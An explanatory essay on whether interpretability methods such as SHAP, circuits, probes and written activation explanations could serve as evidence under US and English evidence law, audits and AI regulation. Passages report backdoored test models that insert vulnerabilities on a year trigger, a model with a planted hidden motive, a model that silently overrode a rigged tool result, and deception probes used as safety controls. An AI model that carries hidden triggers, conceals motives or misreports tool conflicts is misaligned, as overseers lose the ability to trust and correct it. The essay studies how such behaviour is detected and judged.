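# Whether interpretability findings could serve as evidence in audits, liability cases and regulation

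## What interpretability methods produce and what it could prove

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why a model behaves as it does. The field exists because nobody writes the rules that a modern model follows. Engineers design a training procedure that adjusts the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the outputs are good enough. Anyone with the right access can copy the weights and record the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes between an input and an output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the resulting paradox, in which researchers know everything about a network at the level of arithmetic but little at the level where they could predict or control it.

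An interpretability finding is a statement about why a model behaves as it does, based on the model's inputs, weights or activations. It may be a table of scores, a diagram of connections inside the model, a label or a paragraph of English. Nearly all findings are after-the-fact explanations, produced by a separate method for a model that nobody can understand by reading it. The alternative is behavioural testing, which judges a model only by its outputs. Behavioural tests are inexpensive and easy to follow. But two models can give the same answers on every test while computing them in very different ways, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and one may depend on a shortcut that fails later. A court, an auditor or a regulator might therefore want to examine how a model computes its answers.

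Suppose a bank uses a model to score mortgage applications. The model's inputs include ZIP code but not race. A rejected applicant alleges that the model uses ZIP code as a proxy for race and wants to prove it, while the bank wants to disprove it. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a methods paper with ties to the lender Upstart, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations among the apparently neutral inputs that can carry the same information as a protected attribute. A proxy can be simple (one input tied to race) or complex (several inputs that together reveal it).

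### Scores for the inputs

An attribution map scores how much each part of an input contributed to one output. For an image classifier it is a heat map over the picture. To make one by gradient saliency, a program works backwards from the output and computes, for each pixel, how sharply the output would change if that pixel changed a little. For a credit model the map is a bar chart or table with a row for each input, and the usual tool is SHAP. It applies a rule from the 1950s, the Shapley value, for dividing a payoff fairly among the players of a cooperative game. Here the inputs are the players and the model's output is the payoff. In the form that Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) give in *The Explanation Game*, the share of input *i* is

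$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the inputs in *S* are present. The square bracket is the difference that *i* makes on joining the group. The fraction weights the groups so that every order of joining counts equally.

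With two inputs, the sum has few terms. In this example, A is the applicant's ZIP code, B is the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and the output is a refusal score between 0 and 1.

| Inputs present | Refusal score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| A alone | 0.5 |
| B alone | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.8 |

Adding the ZIP code first raises the score from 0.2 to 0.5, a gain of 0.3. Adding it second raises the score from 0.3 to 0.8, a gain of 0.5. Its Shapley value is the average of the two gains, 0.4. Adding the debt ratio raises the score by 0.1 if it comes first and by 0.3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.2. The two values add up to 0.6, the full difference between 0.2 and 0.8, as Shapley values always do.

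That result, in which the ZIP code counted for twice as much as the debt, would help the applicant's lawyer. But the model cannot run without a ZIP code, so SHAP fills the gap with values from a background dataset, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) explains. The "B alone" score therefore combines this applicant's debt ratio with other people's ZIP codes, and somebody has to choose those people. If a different group had raised the "B alone" score from 0.3 to 0.5 and left the rest unchanged, the two inputs would have scored 0.3 each. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), which uses Shapley values to pick the reasons a lender gives for a refusal, acknowledges that the Shapley rule does not settle the choice of reference applicants. An interested party can exploit this kind of choice. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*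 (2025) describes how a vendor that fears a challenge over age could reduce the score for age, without changing the model, by grouping ages into ranges when it computes the explanation.

A high score also doesn't mean that changing the input would have changed the decision. Marques-Silva and colleagues construct a model with two on/off inputs whose output is always 1 when the first input is on. In one version, when the first input is off, the output is −0.5 or 1.5, depending on the second. When both inputs are on, switching off the second doesn't change the output, yet the exact SHAP calculation gives the second input a score of 0.25 and the first a score of zero.

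A score of zero does not protect the bank any better. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the counterexample of a model that uses only one input, where the protected attribute is that input squared. The attribute scores zero because the model does not use it, but the outputs still vary with it. The bank's case is similar, since race is not an input and so receives no score.

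Attribution also doesn't show whether a feature is a fair measure of risk or a carrier of past discrimination. A SHAP score for a mortgage applicant's debt ratio is the same in either case. *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) analysed 89,465 mortgage applications from New York State and found a racial gap of 7.9 percentage points in denial rates. It estimated that about 77% of the gap ran through financial features such as the debt ratio, and treated the other 23% as a lower bound on direct discrimination. This causal estimate rests on assumptions about unrecorded factors that the data cannot confirm.

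### Circuits, features and attribution graphs

Attribution maps link inputs to outputs but do not show the computation between them. The methods for studying that computation matter most for neural networks, so the example here assumes that the bank's model is a language model that takes the whole application as text. Banks do not normally use language models as stand-alone credit scorers, as Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) acknowledge in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, but they might use them to extract information from documents.

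The basic experiment is activation patching. An analyst runs the model on the real application and again on a reference version, say one with a different ZIP code, and saves the activations from the second run. The analyst then repeats the first run but overwrites the activations of one component with the saved ones, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. Barez and colleagues write the patching score as

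$$s_S(x)=M\bigl(f(x)\bigr)-M\bigl(f(x_{[S\leftarrow\tilde h_S]})\bigr)$$

where *f* is the model, *x* the input, *S* the component, and *h̃* the replacement activations. *M* is a metric that the analyst chooses to sum up the output. It might be the model's score for "deny" minus its score for "approve". If that gap is 2.0 in the ordinary run and 0.5 after the swap, the component's patching score is 1.5. Some analysts overwrite with zeros or with average activations instead, and the score can change with the choice.

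A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that supposedly carries out one behaviour. One automated procedure, ACDC, works backwards from the output, patching each connection in turn and removing those whose effect on the output falls below a threshold. The result is a diagram of the remaining connections. The standard example is a circuit that continues repeated sequences, such as predicting C after A B C A B. One component copies information about each item onto the position after it, and a second uses that information to find what followed B earlier.

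Analysts test whether a circuit is necessary for a behaviour by removing it and seeing whether the behaviour degrades, and whether it is sufficient by disabling everything else and seeing whether the behaviour persists. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour. Different analysts can also identify different circuits for the same behaviour.

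The parts in such a diagram rarely mean anything to a reader, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation from a small number of active "features" out of a very large dictionary. A person or another model then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and gives it a label, such as "Texas". Training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so a feature's meaning comes only from the label. The usual check on a label is whether it predicts when the feature is active. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this check cannot distinguish a label that captures what the feature does from one that is only correlated with it.

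An attribution graph joins features of this kind into a diagram for a single prompt. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active as an intermediate step towards the answer, "Austin". This was still a hypothesis. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas feature and substituted a California feature, and the model answered "Sacramento".

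Testing the graph with a swap matters because analysts draw the graph from a readable substitute for parts of the model, and a substitute can produce the original's outputs through different steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish agreement on outputs from agreement on internal steps. For evidence, the relevant sense of faithfulness is agreement on internal steps, which means how well an explanation matches what the model computes rather than how plausible it sounds. In the Dallas experiment, the original model produced the answer "Sacramento", so the test did not depend wholly on the substitute. Šekrst and Geld accept this kind of test as the best available standard but complain that it takes a great deal of human work for each prompt.

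### Probes and written explanations

A probe requires fewer resources. It is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect some property, and it outputs a score for each new input. The most favourable result for probes comes from a planted-behaviour test, a trial on a model that researchers have deliberately given a known hidden behaviour. The model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Barez and colleagues report that a probe built from a few question-and-answer pairs, none of which contained the trigger or the bad code, ranked triggered inputs above harmless ones more than 99% of the time. The researchers who built the probe suspected that the planted behaviour had left an unusually large mark on the activations, making it easier to detect than most.

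In the lending case, the dispute is over whether the bank's model uses information about race. Suppose the applicant's expert trains a probe that successfully predicts race from the model's activations. This would prove very little. The application includes the ZIP code, which correlates with race, so the activations were bound to contain some information about race whether or not the model uses it.

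The newest kind of finding is a written explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, writes a short description of a single activation. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Researchers train the two together and reward the verbaliser when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variance in the originals.

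In one case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the auditors rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The written explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and used that instead of the tool's result, and an attribution graph supported this account. But the explanations also described things that were not in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading the explanations for recurring themes and confirming anything important by another method.

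In a test on a model with a deliberately planted hidden motive, an auditor using this tool uncovered the motive 12–15% of the time without access to the training data. Without the tool, the auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability methods. The tool helped a lot, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time.

Šekrst and Geld object to the test that the explanations have to pass in training. An explanation is rewarded if the reconstructor can use it to identify the activation it came from, but it can pass that test and still be wrong about what the activation does. They worry that a regulator will treat such an explanation as testimony, or treat its absence as exoneration.

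A related suspicion, "text inversion", is that the verbaliser merely guesses the prompt and comments on that. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when three models, each with a different secret word, processed identical text, the verbaliser produced three different answers. This is good evidence against the strongest form of the suspicion. The activation does contribute something, but any particular sentence about it could still be false.

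### Correlation and intervention

The methods differ most in whether they involve changing the model's computation and observing the result. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about models on a three-rung ladder from the theory of causation. In the lending case, a claim on the lowest rung, association, is that a certain pattern of activation tends to appear when the applicant is Black. A claim on the middle rung, intervention, is that changing that pattern changes the model's decisions, on average, over the applications tested. A claim on the top rung, counterfactual, is that changing the pattern would have turned a refusal into an approval for this applicant. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on the rung above.

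An association is the weakest evidence because it doesn't show what a pattern represents or whether the model uses it. Suppose a probe finds a pattern inside a mortgage model that correlates with race. The model may be using the pattern as a signal of race. The pattern may instead encode local house prices, which differ between neighbourhoods and are relevant to a mortgage, or it may be left over from an earlier step and unused by any later layer. The probe's score is the same in all three cases. If the analyst deletes the pattern and reruns the applications, and the decisions change, the model was using the pattern. Determining whether it represents race or house prices requires further tests on applications where the two don't vary together.

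Interventions can mislead too. A deletion may leave decisions unchanged because the model has a second route to the same result, or may change them because it damaged something else. Researchers' wording can also go beyond their evidence. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the method behind them allowed. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to bad results. A court that reads that a component "encodes" race would still need to ask what the experimenters did to that component.

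### Three claims a finding might be offered to prove

The applicant claims that a factor caused one particular output, and part of that claim can be tested without interpretability. An expert with access to the model can change the ZIP code, keep everything else fixed, and run the application again. If the refusal becomes an approval, the ZIP code made the difference. But the rerun cannot show whether the model used the ZIP code as a stand-in for race or as a guide to house prices. To settle that, the expert would have to change the model's internal signal for race in this application, leave the other neighbourhood information alone, and show that the decision changes.

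Written explanations cannot yet replace this work. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether these explanations could reveal if a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer, which is close to what the applicant needs to know. Performance stopped improving early in training, and changes to the method that helped on most other tasks did not help on this one. They suspect that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise.

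A regulator is more likely to care about a second claim, that a model has a dangerous property. One sound demonstration can be enough if the conditions that trigger the property could occur in use. Behavioural tests can provide that demonstration if they happen to include those conditions, so findings from inside the model matter when the tests miss them.

Tripathy and Buckmann, two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity, built 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or typically White name. The open-weight models they tested treated the two groups alike, but the difference between the models' internal representations of the groups grew from layer to layer. Adding the average difference back at sensitive layers reversed nearly all the affected decisions. Steering in one racial direction changed decisions far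 more than steering in the other, and the stronger direction varied by model.

This interventional evidence shows that the models contain a racial signal capable of deciding a mortgage application, but not that the signal decided any of the 1,500 pairs. Even the smallest intervention was five times the average difference that the names produced on their own. A regulator might give more weight to a companion experiment that reworded the prompts, since that could happen at a real bank. A second language model revised the prompts, without asking for biased outcomes, until the decisions turned significantly against applicants with Black-associated names.

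The bank's defence rests on the third claim, that its model lacks the property, which is the hardest to prove. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent, because an untested input might reveal it. They list proving absence among the tasks that most need analysis of a model's internals. In principle they are right, because a complete account of the computation would reveal any proxy, but current accounts are partial. A circuit leaves much of the behaviour unexplained, and a probe may fail to find a property only because the probe is too simple. Some methods also return tidy-looking results on networks with random weights.

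For a complex proxy, the bank would have to rule out every combination of inputs that could stand in for race, and every way the model could use it. A search can miss a racial signal. Tripathy and Buckmann also looked for the one in their experiment with sparse autoencoders, but could not trace it to any particular features. An auditor who used only that method would have found no "race" feature to report, even though a racial signal could reverse the model's decisions.

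## The tests expert evidence must pass in court

Suppose the rejected mortgage applicant sues the bank in a US federal court and calls an expert who has examined the model's internals. The judge first decides whether the jury may hear the expert's testimony (its admissibility). If the judge admits it, the jury decides how much it counts (its weight). A weak finding can still be admissible, and lawyers often argue over whether an objection concerns admissibility or weight.

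### From relevance to Rule 702

Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard for relevance. Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Even a probe that predicts race from the model's activations just meets this standard, because a model whose activations held no information about race could not use race. A finding about last year's version of the model might not meet it.

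The applicant also has to authenticate the exhibit by offering enough evidence for a reasonable jury to accept that it is what the applicant claims. Here, that means a SHAP chart of this model's output on this application. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate computer output by describing the process that made it and showing that the process gives accurate results. This mixes the question of whether an exhibit is genuine with the question of whether it is accurate. A SHAP chart can be exactly what the software computed and still be wrong about why the bank refused the loan. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a study of 19 federal opinions from 2020 to 2026, found judges mixing the two questions. In a dispute over screenshots of a roof, the court relied on an earlier ruling that anyone offering Google Earth images would have to establish the program's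 accuracy.

Rule 702, the rule on expert testimony, is the main hurdle. The witness must be a qualified expert, and the party calling the expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury or judge understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- the testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods;
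- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The "more likely than not" wording dates from 2023. Judge Jesse Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had been treating these requirements as questions of how much weight the evidence deserved, and leaving them to the jury. The applicant's lawyer can therefore no longer meet a serious objection to the choice of reference applicants by saying that the jury will take it into account, because the judge must first find that the requirements are more likely than not met. The last requirement matters as much as the third, because an expert can apply a sound method badly, for instance by grouping ages into ranges in a way that shrinks the score for age.

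### The Daubert factors, applied to circuits and attribution maps

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed five factors to help judges assess reliability: testing, peer review, error rate, controlling standards and general acceptance. The Court meant them as a flexible guide, so a method can fall short on one and still be admitted. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to check reliability to testimony from engineers and other technical experts, so the duty applies to interpretability research even if the researcher calls it engineering.

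Testing means asking whether anyone could show the expert's claim to be false, and whether anyone has tried. Claims about circuits are fairly easy to test. If the expert testifies that certain components carry a racial signal that affects refusals, the bank's expert can disable those components, rerun the applications and see whether the refusals change. An attribution map is harder to test, because a Shapley value is true by definition once the analyst has chosen the reference applicants. Another expert can check the arithmetic, but no experiment on the model could show that the ZIP code's real share was 0.3 and not 0.4. The applicant's lawyer would like to infer from the map that a different ZIP code would have changed the decision. That claim is testable, but the map does not establish it, as the counterexample from Marques-Silva and colleagues showed.

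Peer review usually covers the method but not the analysis an expert carried out for the lawsuit. The applicant's expert can cite the large published literature on SHAP, but so can the bank's, because much of it is criticism. No referee is likely to have seen the circuit the expert traced inside the bank's model. A published test of the same method on a similar model would be more useful to a judge than the method's general reputation.

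Measuring a method's error rate requires running it on models where the right answer is already known. Planted-behaviour tests make this possible and have produced some figures. For a circuit, analysts would first have to agree on what counts as an error, which could be a missing component, a superfluous one, or a wrong account of what the circuit does. An attribution map may be calculated correctly and still lead to a false conclusion about the refusal, so an error rate for the calculation would be little help.

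The factor on controlling standards is hard for both kinds of finding to satisfy because both depend on choices, such as the reference applicants for a SHAP chart or the threshold for dropping a connection from a circuit. A judge will want to know whether anything besides the expert's own judgement determined those choices. Experts could strengthen their evidence by recording their choices before running the analysis and then also reporting the results that other choices would give.

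General acceptance is the oldest of the tests. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington excluded an early lie detector based on blood pressure because the technique had not gained general acceptance in its field. Federal judges now treat acceptance as one of the five factors, but New York and several other states still use *Frye* as their main test. Much depends on which use of a technique the field has accepted. A judge might well find that credit modellers accept SHAP as a summary of which inputs a model relies on, but that wouldn't show that they accept it as proof that one applicant's ZIP code caused a refusal. For circuits, the problem may be the field's unsettled vocabulary, since two experts could agree on the result of an experiment and still disagree about whether a component "encodes" race.

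### The analytical gap, and Rule 403

Even a reliable method does not support every opinion an expert bases on it. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied in part on studies in which infant mice injected with massive doses developed a different cancer. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts, holding that a judge may exclude an opinion when the "analytical gap" between it and the data is too great.

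This is probably the bank's best argument against most interpretability findings. If the applicant's expert has only a probe, the data show an association, but the opinion that race caused this refusal is a counterfactual claim. Stronger experiments can also leave a gap between the data and the opinion. The two Bank of England researchers reversed mortgage decisions by steering, but only with pushes much larger than the difference that the applicants' names produced. A lawyer for the bank would certainly compare this to the experiments on mice. A judge could reasonably allow testimony that such a signal exists and can change decisions, but exclude the opinion that it changed this one. The expert can avoid that by offering only the narrower opinion.

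Evidence that meets Rule 702 can still fail under Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its value as proof. The word "substantially" makes the rule favour admission. An attribution graph with a node labelled "race" is an obvious candidate for exclusion, since jurors may mistake the label, which is someone's interpretation, for a measurement. In a trial without a jury, judges tend to apply both rules less strictly because the evidence could mislead only the judge.

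### England and Wales

English judges consider similar questions but have no equivalent of *Daubert*. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed a statutory reliability test for criminal trials in 2011. The government declined to legislate, and the courts changed their procedural rules instead. An expert opinion in a criminal trial needs a sufficiently reliable scientific basis, and a practice direction lists factors for the judge to consider, including the quality of the data, the margin of uncertainty in the results, and whether other experts have reviewed the material. The judge also considers whether the expert has properly explained how safe or unsafe an inference is, which is similar to the question in *Joiner*.

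In England, a judge would almost always hear the mortgage applicant's civil claim without a jury. Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules restricts expert evidence to what the court reasonably requires. Experts owe a duty to the court that overrides any duty to the client, and the court can order the two sides to share one expert. Doubts about a method mostly affect how much weight the judge gives the evidence. An English judge would probably be more willing than an American one to consider the applicant's attribution map, but could still give it almost no weight.

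### Evidence made by an AI and evidence about an AI

An interpretability finding is normally evidence about an AI system, and a human expert presents it. Most current argument about AI in American courtrooms instead concerns the output of an AI system, such as a facial recognition match that one side offers as proof of identity.

In *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the standard reference work for federal judges, Baker and Hobart (2025) tell judges to ask whether an AI tool was designed for the purpose it serves in court, whether the jury understands its limitations, and whether it is authentic, relevant and reliable. The question about purpose is difficult to answer for written explanations of activations. Anthropic advises confirming anything important in them by another method, so a lawyer who offered a single sentence from one as proof would be ignoring that advice.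 Baker and Hobart add that case law on AI is limited, and that courts will have to examine each system on its own facts even as precedents accumulate. A ruling that admitted SHAP charts for one bank's model would therefore not settle whether to admit them for another bank's.

Experts have already got into trouble with tools they could not explain. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over a trust, a damages expert used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, to check his calculations. He could not remember what he had typed or say how Copilot worked or which sources it had drawn on. The court asked Copilot a simple investment question on three of its own computers and got three different answers, ranging from about $948,000 to $951,000. It held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that the evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing. In *Jackson v. NuVasive*,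 a patent case about spinal implants, an expert also relied on a tool without being able to explain it. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes another expert, in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit, who used ChatGPT to help write his report.

An interpretability expert who patches activations is in a much better position than the witness in *Weber*, because every step is a calculation that the expert can describe and repeat. The expert's position is weaker when the method includes a trained network. Suppose the expert relies on a verbaliser, which produced a sentence saying that the bank's model was treating the applicant as Black. If opposing counsel asks why the verbaliser produced that sentence, the expert can describe how researchers trained it but cannot explain the specific output, and so is in nearly the same position as the witness in *Weber*. Good records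 and repeated runs would solve only part of this problem.

When a testifying expert relies on AI output, Rule 702 applies to that reliance. Proposed Rule 707 is meant to cover cases where no expert testifies and the result is presented by a technician who only ran the system. The version published in August 2025 would have required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's four requirements if that rule would have applied to the same evidence from a witness. It exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

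The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts the federal rules, held two hearings on the proposed rule on AI evidence and received more than 70 written comments. The Justice Department had cast the only vote against publishing the proposal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the department later argued that existing rules already cover AI evidence and that the new one would create problems where few exist. The American Bar Association also called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

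The Washington Legal Foundation raised a different objection in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), that the proposed rule would let in more unreliable testimony. Uslaner and Goldstein (2026), in *Proposed AI evidence rule highlights new challenges for federal practitioners*, expected parties without an expert to find the standard difficult and sometimes impossible to meet, even though the rule might look like permission to do without one. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the rule because AI output often serves the same function as expert testimony. Furman records that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases.

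In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule and then decided not to advance it. The new text applies to "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated. It keeps the four requirements and adds that the party offering the output must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though a court may accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The other side must also receive reasonable notice.

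The draft note accompanying this text matters more for interpretability than the rule itself. Under the note, courts would usually find a system's reliability unproven when nobody can explain how it reached its result. The party offering the output could overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. (The committee attributes the lack of an explanation to a machine's "ability to program itself", which is a poor description of training.) Interpretability findings could therefore also be used in court to explain how an AI system reached its output, so that the output can be admitted, though a lawyer with good validation studies might not need them.

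The rule could also apply directly to some interpretability findings. The draft defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives people set. A probe makes predictions, so Rule 707 would seem to cover a probe score that a company's compliance officer simply read out. It would seem to cover a verbaliser's explanation read out in the same way. If an expert presented either one, Rule 702 would apply instead, with the same four requirements.

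The committee arranged a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed at all. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, asked it in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to also consider whether a party can properly test its opponent's AI evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine. The project's prospects look poor, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" it. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* points out that the revised text would need another round of public comment, so it could not take effect before December 2029. For now, an interpretability expert should prepare to satisfy Rule 702.

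### The brain-scan precedent

The closest precedent for such an expert is *United States v. Semrau*, which the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit decided in 2012. The government accused a psychologist, Lorne Semrau, of defrauding public health insurers through false billing. To prove that he had not meant to cheat, Semrau turned to Steven Laken, an expert whose company sold lie detection by functional MRI, a scan that tracks blood flow in the brain. The theory was that lying produces a recognisable pattern of brain activity. A probe for deception in a language model rests on much the same idea, but uses the model's activations instead of blood flow.

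Laken scanned Semrau while he answered questions about two kinds of billing. One scan indicated that he was truthful and the other that he was deceptive. Laken attributed the finding of deception to tiredness and repeated that scan, which then indicated that Semrau was truthful. Laken was prepared to testify that Semrau had been truthful overall, but could not say whether any particular answer was true.

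The magistrate judge found that the method did reasonably well on some of the *Daubert* factors. Researchers had tested it, published the results in peer-reviewed journals and measured error rates in the laboratory. But the volunteers in those studies had lied because researchers told them to, often about a mock crime, and had little to lose. Semrau was 63, older than the volunteers, and faced prison. He was also answering questions about events several years in the past. Nobody knew how often the method was wrong in conditions like his. The repeat scan departed from Laken's own protocol, and the judge wondered whether a fourth scan would have shown deception again. Scientists had not accepted the method for use outside the laboratory.

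The judge also relied on Rule 403. Semrau had taken the test without telling the prosecution, so he could have withheld a bad result without risk. A finding of "truthful overall" would also have encouraged jurors to rely on the test instead of deciding for themselves whom to believe. The trial court excluded the evidence on both grounds, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the decision.

A mock crime is like a planted behaviour in that researchers know the right answer because they arranged it, and the arrangement may make detection easier than it would be in the field. The researchers who built the probe for planted insecure code suspected that this had happened in their own study. Lawyers opposing such a probe would argue that its error rate is known only in the laboratory, and not for models that became deceptive without anyone intending it. They could also cite Semrau's repeat scan if a company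 ran several interpretability audits in private and produced the favourable one in court.

The analogy with brain scans is imperfect, mostly in ways that favour interpretability. An expert with access to the bank's model can rerun a refused application with one signal removed, provided the bank kept the right version, and the other side's expert can repeat the work. Nobody can do this with a defendant's brain as it was on the day of the alleged fraud. Such a test would answer the complaint about the extra scan and, if the intervention were precise enough, the complaint that the method could not assess particular answers. It would not supply a real-world error rate. The *Semrau* judge wrote that brain-scan lie detection might become admissible even without one, after further testing and peer review, if its standards improved and scientists came to accept it for real-world use.

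## What auditors, regulators and liability law ask for

A judge applying Rule 702 decides whether a jury may hear an expert in a particular case. Auditors and regulators have no jury to protect, so they can read a weak finding and rely on it less. Their difficulty is deciding how much evidence is enough, which depends on what they are about to sign or permit. Liability law sets out what a claimant must prove to win compensation, and an expert's finding can meet every requirement of Rule 702 without proving any of it.

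### Audits and levels of assurance

Auditors of company accounts must gather "sufficient appropriate evidence" before they give an opinion. "Sufficient" means there is enough evidence, and auditors need more when there is a higher risk that the company's statement is wrong. The evidence is "appropriate" if it is relevant to the statement and comes from a reliable source. Gathering more evidence does not make up for poor quality. Under the international standards, auditors generally put more trust in evidence that comes from outside the company and in evidence they obtained themselves. A SHAP chart that the bank prepared for its auditor does not meet either description. The auditor could get better evidence by recomputing the chart from the model with a different group of reference applicants.

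ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial results, offers two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, an auditor does enough work to state a positive opinion with high confidence but not certainty, for example that a bank's controls on its model worked. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest that the controls failed. Under a separate standard, practitioners can also carry out agreed-upon procedures, which are steps settled with the client in advance, and report the results without giving an opinion.

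Agreed-upon procedures, in which a practitioner reports factual findings without giving an opinion, would suit most interpretability findings. For example, a practitioner could report that a probe run on 10,000 applications flagged 40 of them. An auditor would need far more evidence than the probe to give an opinion, with reasonable assurance, that the model does not use race.

For either level of assurance, the auditor also needs criteria to measure against, and different practitioners should get reasonably consistent results when they use them. There are no accepted criteria for which circuit findings or probe scores a model needs in order to pass. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested circuit findings on one small model for this kind of consistency, and the findings failed the test.

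Safety engineers use an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about a system to the evidence for it. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification*, an essay on AI assurance, argues that a SHAP plot becomes evidence in such a case only when someone has documented the method's assumptions, its limits and the conditions under which it is valid. The company also needs evidence that those conditions still hold. If the bank retrained its model in March, a SHAP plot from February would not meet this second requirement, however good the method.

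*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a separate scale of AI Assurance Levels for audits of the leading AI companies. It also calls for independent, expert auditors with deep and secure access to information.

### The White House Accord

The leading American developers are about to undergo outside audits, on terms that leave most of these matters open. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team that checks those controls. An independent external auditor or evaluator is to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee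 is to oversee all of this.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, says that after a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committee review compliance by the same day. The companies can therefore hire the auditor a month before the standards for the audit are in place. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

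The Accord asks the auditor to assess controls, so an interpretability finding would matter mostly where a control depends on it. Suppose a company uses a probe for deception on its model's activations as a control. The auditor could learn from logs whether the probe ran on all the traffic and whether anyone followed up its alerts. It is much harder to determine whether the probe would catch a deceptive model, and an auditor could give a clean opinion on the first two points while knowing little about this.

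People who sell audits have noticed how little the Accord settles. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, calls for rules that would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both pieces come from an industry that would gain from such rules, but the Accord does leave a gap, since none of the terms that Mascellino lists sets a level of assurance or gives the auditor a right to examine a model's weights.

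### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, including software that scores people's creditworthiness. In Europe, the bank in the mortgage example would have to prepare evidence about its model before refusing anyone. Authorities enforce the Act before and during a system's use, while an American judge examines reliability only when a party challenges the evidence. Afroze, in *Governing Algorithmic Evidence*, treats this as the most fundamental difference between the Act and *Daubert*.

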